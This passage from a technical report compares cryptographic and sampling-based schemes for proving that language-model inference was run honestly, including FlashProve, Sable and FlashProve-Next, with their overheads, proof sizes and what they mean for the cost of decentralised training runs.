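On two sets of text, the whole-number version's greedy token differed from the ordinary 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. A provider that serves the 16-bit model would therefore sometimes be unable to prove its own honest answers. FlashProve's developers ran no benchmarks to measure how these differences affect task performance.

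A commitment to a closed model shows that the same weights produced the answers, but not which model those weights belong to. If the provider committed to a weaker model from the start, the proofs would still be valid, so somebody the customer trusts has to test the committed model and vouch for it.

FlashProve's developers used the proof assistant Lean to verify the protocol's main security guarantees. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, notes that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code may not match exactly. Two programs check proofs, a fast one in C++ and a slow one in Lean, and they agreed on every test proof. The program that generates the proofs has not been formally verified. A bug in it shouldn't let a false answer pass, but it could leak information about the model's weights. Anthropic describes the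 work as "intermediate progress".

### How large is the overhead?

According to Anthropic, proving inference cryptographically takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, measured against vLLM running an 8-bit version on eight H100s. Pogorelec reports an overhead of about 72 times across runs and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

The ordinary server used as the baseline could be faster. By a rough calculation, the 94-fold overhead implies that each of its GPUs processed about 10,500 tokens per second, which uses less than a fifth of an H100's peak speed for 8-bit arithmetic. If better software doubled the server's speed, the overhead would rise to nearly 190 times.

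Song, however, describes the baseline as prefill time, and decode is three to five times slower by Karvonen and colleagues' figures. The overhead relative to generating the answer would then be only about 14 to 31 times.

### Sable's exact whole-number model

Sable, from MoonMath.ai, covers much of what FlashProve leaves out. It defines an integer version of the model in which the inputs determine every rounding step and sampling decision. A proof covers every token in the answer, where the answer stops, and the random draws, which depend on a number the customer supplies. Only one answer is then correct, so a worker can't choose among samples, stop early or insert a sentence.

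The provider has to serve this whole-number model instead of the ordinary one. The whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same greedy token as the 16-bit model at 86.3% of positions, and its perplexity was 8.3% higher. The whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on general knowledge and school maths.

Proving 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B took 92.5 seconds on one workstation GPU. Solberg puts the overhead at 41 to 50 times, but the baseline is Sable's own whole-number serving program, so the figure isn't directly comparable with FlashProve's.

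Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, so a provider of a closed model would leak its weights after about 20,000 proofs. The leak doesn't matter for open-weight models, where the simpler commitment is an advantage because anyone can recompute it from the downloaded weights. The proofs are also large, at 141 MB for 4,096 tokens.

### Proving ordinary floating-point inference

FlashProve-Next, which despite its name comes from an independent researcher, lets the provider keep its ordinary serving software. The software records intermediate values in a trace as it runs, and the provider commits to the trace. Afterwards, a separate program proves that a random sample of steps in the trace is correct to within the expected rounding error. In tests on five models, none of about 3.8 million honest blocks and rows of calculations exceeded the rounding tolerances.

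The proof shows that the provider has a trace that mostly follows the rules. It doesn't show which GPU did the work or when, but Song argues that building such a trace afterwards takes at least as much computation as running the model honestly.

"Mostly" is a weak standard at the default settings, because a provider can skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every answer and still pass. This limit follows from the number of samples. If half of the steps are bad, the probability that 105 random samples all miss them is 1 in 2¹⁰⁵. The probability has to be this small because a dishonest provider can keep altering the trace and trying again until it gets a favourable sample. Lowering the tolerated share from 50% to 10% raises the number of samples from 105 to 691 for each of three groups of checks, and the proof then takes about 6.6 times the resources.

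Song chose the defaults to catch providers that save money by replacing or quantising the whole model. A saboteur who adds one sentence to a rollout stays far below either limit. In long texts, a provider could also ignore the earlier tokens that matter least to attention. At 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, the best possible version of this shortcut would save 19% to 37% of the computation and stay within the rounding tolerance, even under the stricter form of the check.

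The systems compare as follows, though they ran on different GPUs:

| System | Model | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2 13B | 803 s for 2,048 tokens | 188 kB | 4 s | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 221 s for 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 18.8 MB per request | 17–21 s | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | 19 s | No |
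| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B | 450 s | 8 MB | 0.01 s | Intended, but not yet proved for this version |

FlashProve-Next's result is for a far smaller model, with a security setting less demanding than its default. Its tests on larger models cover only parts of the proof.

### Opening only part of the computation

In much lighter schemes, the worker commits to the model's activations and the customer asks to see a few of them. These schemes don't prove that every step is correct.

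Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, check a random path through the model. The customer picks one output value and asks for the values in the previous layer that feed into it. It then tests whether

output value = activation function(sum of each input × its weight)

The customer picks one of those inputs at random, checks it the same way, and repeats this until it reaches the prompt. Checking isolated values worked less well because differences between models appeared mainly in the late layers.

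This reduces the worker's proving time from minutes to milliseconds, but the guarantee is much weaker. The method can detect a model that behaves very differently from the right one, because its activations won't fit the right model's weights in many places. Anchuri and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier and Llama 2 7B. Several natural ways of forging the activations failed, but they don't prove that every forgery would fail.

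A small change is much harder to catch. Suppose a worker alters one activation in a layer of 4,096 and computes everything after it correctly. A random path has about a one in 4,096 chance of passing through that activation, so 100 paths would catch the change only 2.4% of the time. The openings also reveal some of the weights and activations, so the basic method doesn't suit closed models.

TensorCommitments, the scheme that Baser and colleagues compared with TOPLOC, opens selected layers instead of random paths. It represents the activations as a polynomial in several variables, which is faster to compute than a polynomial in one variable. An algorithm chooses which layers to check by ranking their likely influence on the output. For Llama 2, the scheme adds 0.97% to the worker's time. Checking takes 0.12% of the time needed for inference, and the customer can do it without a GPU.

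The scheme depends on a trusted party to generate its public parameters and keep the secret behind them hidden, because anyone who had that secret could forge openings. A valid opening also proves only that a value hasn't changed since the worker committed to it, not that the model produced it. Whether the customer detects a wrong answer therefore depends on which layers they examine, so the guarantee is statistical.

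Like fingerprints, neither of these schemes would by itself show that a worker sampled its tokens honestly.

### The cost for a training run

INTELLECT-2 used about 4.5 times as much computation to generate rollouts as to train. The table uses an overhead of 80 times, from the middle of FlashProve's range, and SYNTHETIC-2's figure for replay, which is a twenty-fifth of the computation needed for generation.

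| Work | Units of computation |
|---|---|
| Training | 1 |
| Generating the rollouts | 4.5 |
| Replaying every rollout | 4.5 ÷ 25 = 0.18 |
| Proving 1% of rollouts | 4.5 × 80 × 0.01 = 3.6 |
| Proving every rollout | 4.5 × 80 = 360 |

These figures are illustrative because they combine measurements from different models and machines. On these assumptions, proving 1% of the rollouts takes 20 times as much computation as replaying all of them.

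The gap narrows if, as Song says, FlashProve's overhead is relative to prefill. A replay is a prefill, so one proof would take about as much computation as 80 replays. Proving 1% of rollouts would take slightly less computation than replaying all of them, but would leave the other 99% unchecked.

Sable's measurements on Qwen2.5-32B give a more concrete estimate, because that model is the same size as INTELLECT-2. Each INTELLECT-2 training step used at least 4,096 answers. If each answer had 4,096 tokens, proving them all would take about 105 hours on one GPU. Each step lasted about 21 minutes, so keeping up would take 300 GPUs. At Solberg's estimate of 6.4 cents per proof, each step would cost about $260. The proofs would total about 580 GB, compared with 62 GB for each broadcast of the model's weights.

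Proofs also shift the cost from the validator to the worker. A validator can use a larger machine to replay the output of a worker's gaming card, but with FlashProve the worker needs its own 80 GB GPU or has to pay someone else to make the proof.

Proofs may be more useful for settling disputes than for routine checks. In EigenAI's system, for example, an honest worker with a valid proof wouldn't have to depend on the validators' votes. The network would pay for proofs only when somebody challenged an answer, but every worker would have to serve a model that the proof system supports.

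None of these systems proves training updates. Sun, Li and Zhang thought in 2024 that training a large language model might be too complex for practical proofs. Proofs of inference therefore don't replace scoring the updates in a run like Covenant-72B.

### Use in open networks

INTELLECT-2, SYNTHETIC-2, grail and Covenant-72B all relied on other checks. DGrid AI's design includes zero-knowledge proofs, but its performance figures come from simulations.

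Companies are also developing proof systems as products. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Lagrange Labs developed with several universities for complete language-model inference. Lagrange Labs says that DeepProve has generated more than 12 million AI proofs. That suggests considerable use, but the total doesn't show how many were for large language models, or whether an open network used any to decide which workers to pay.
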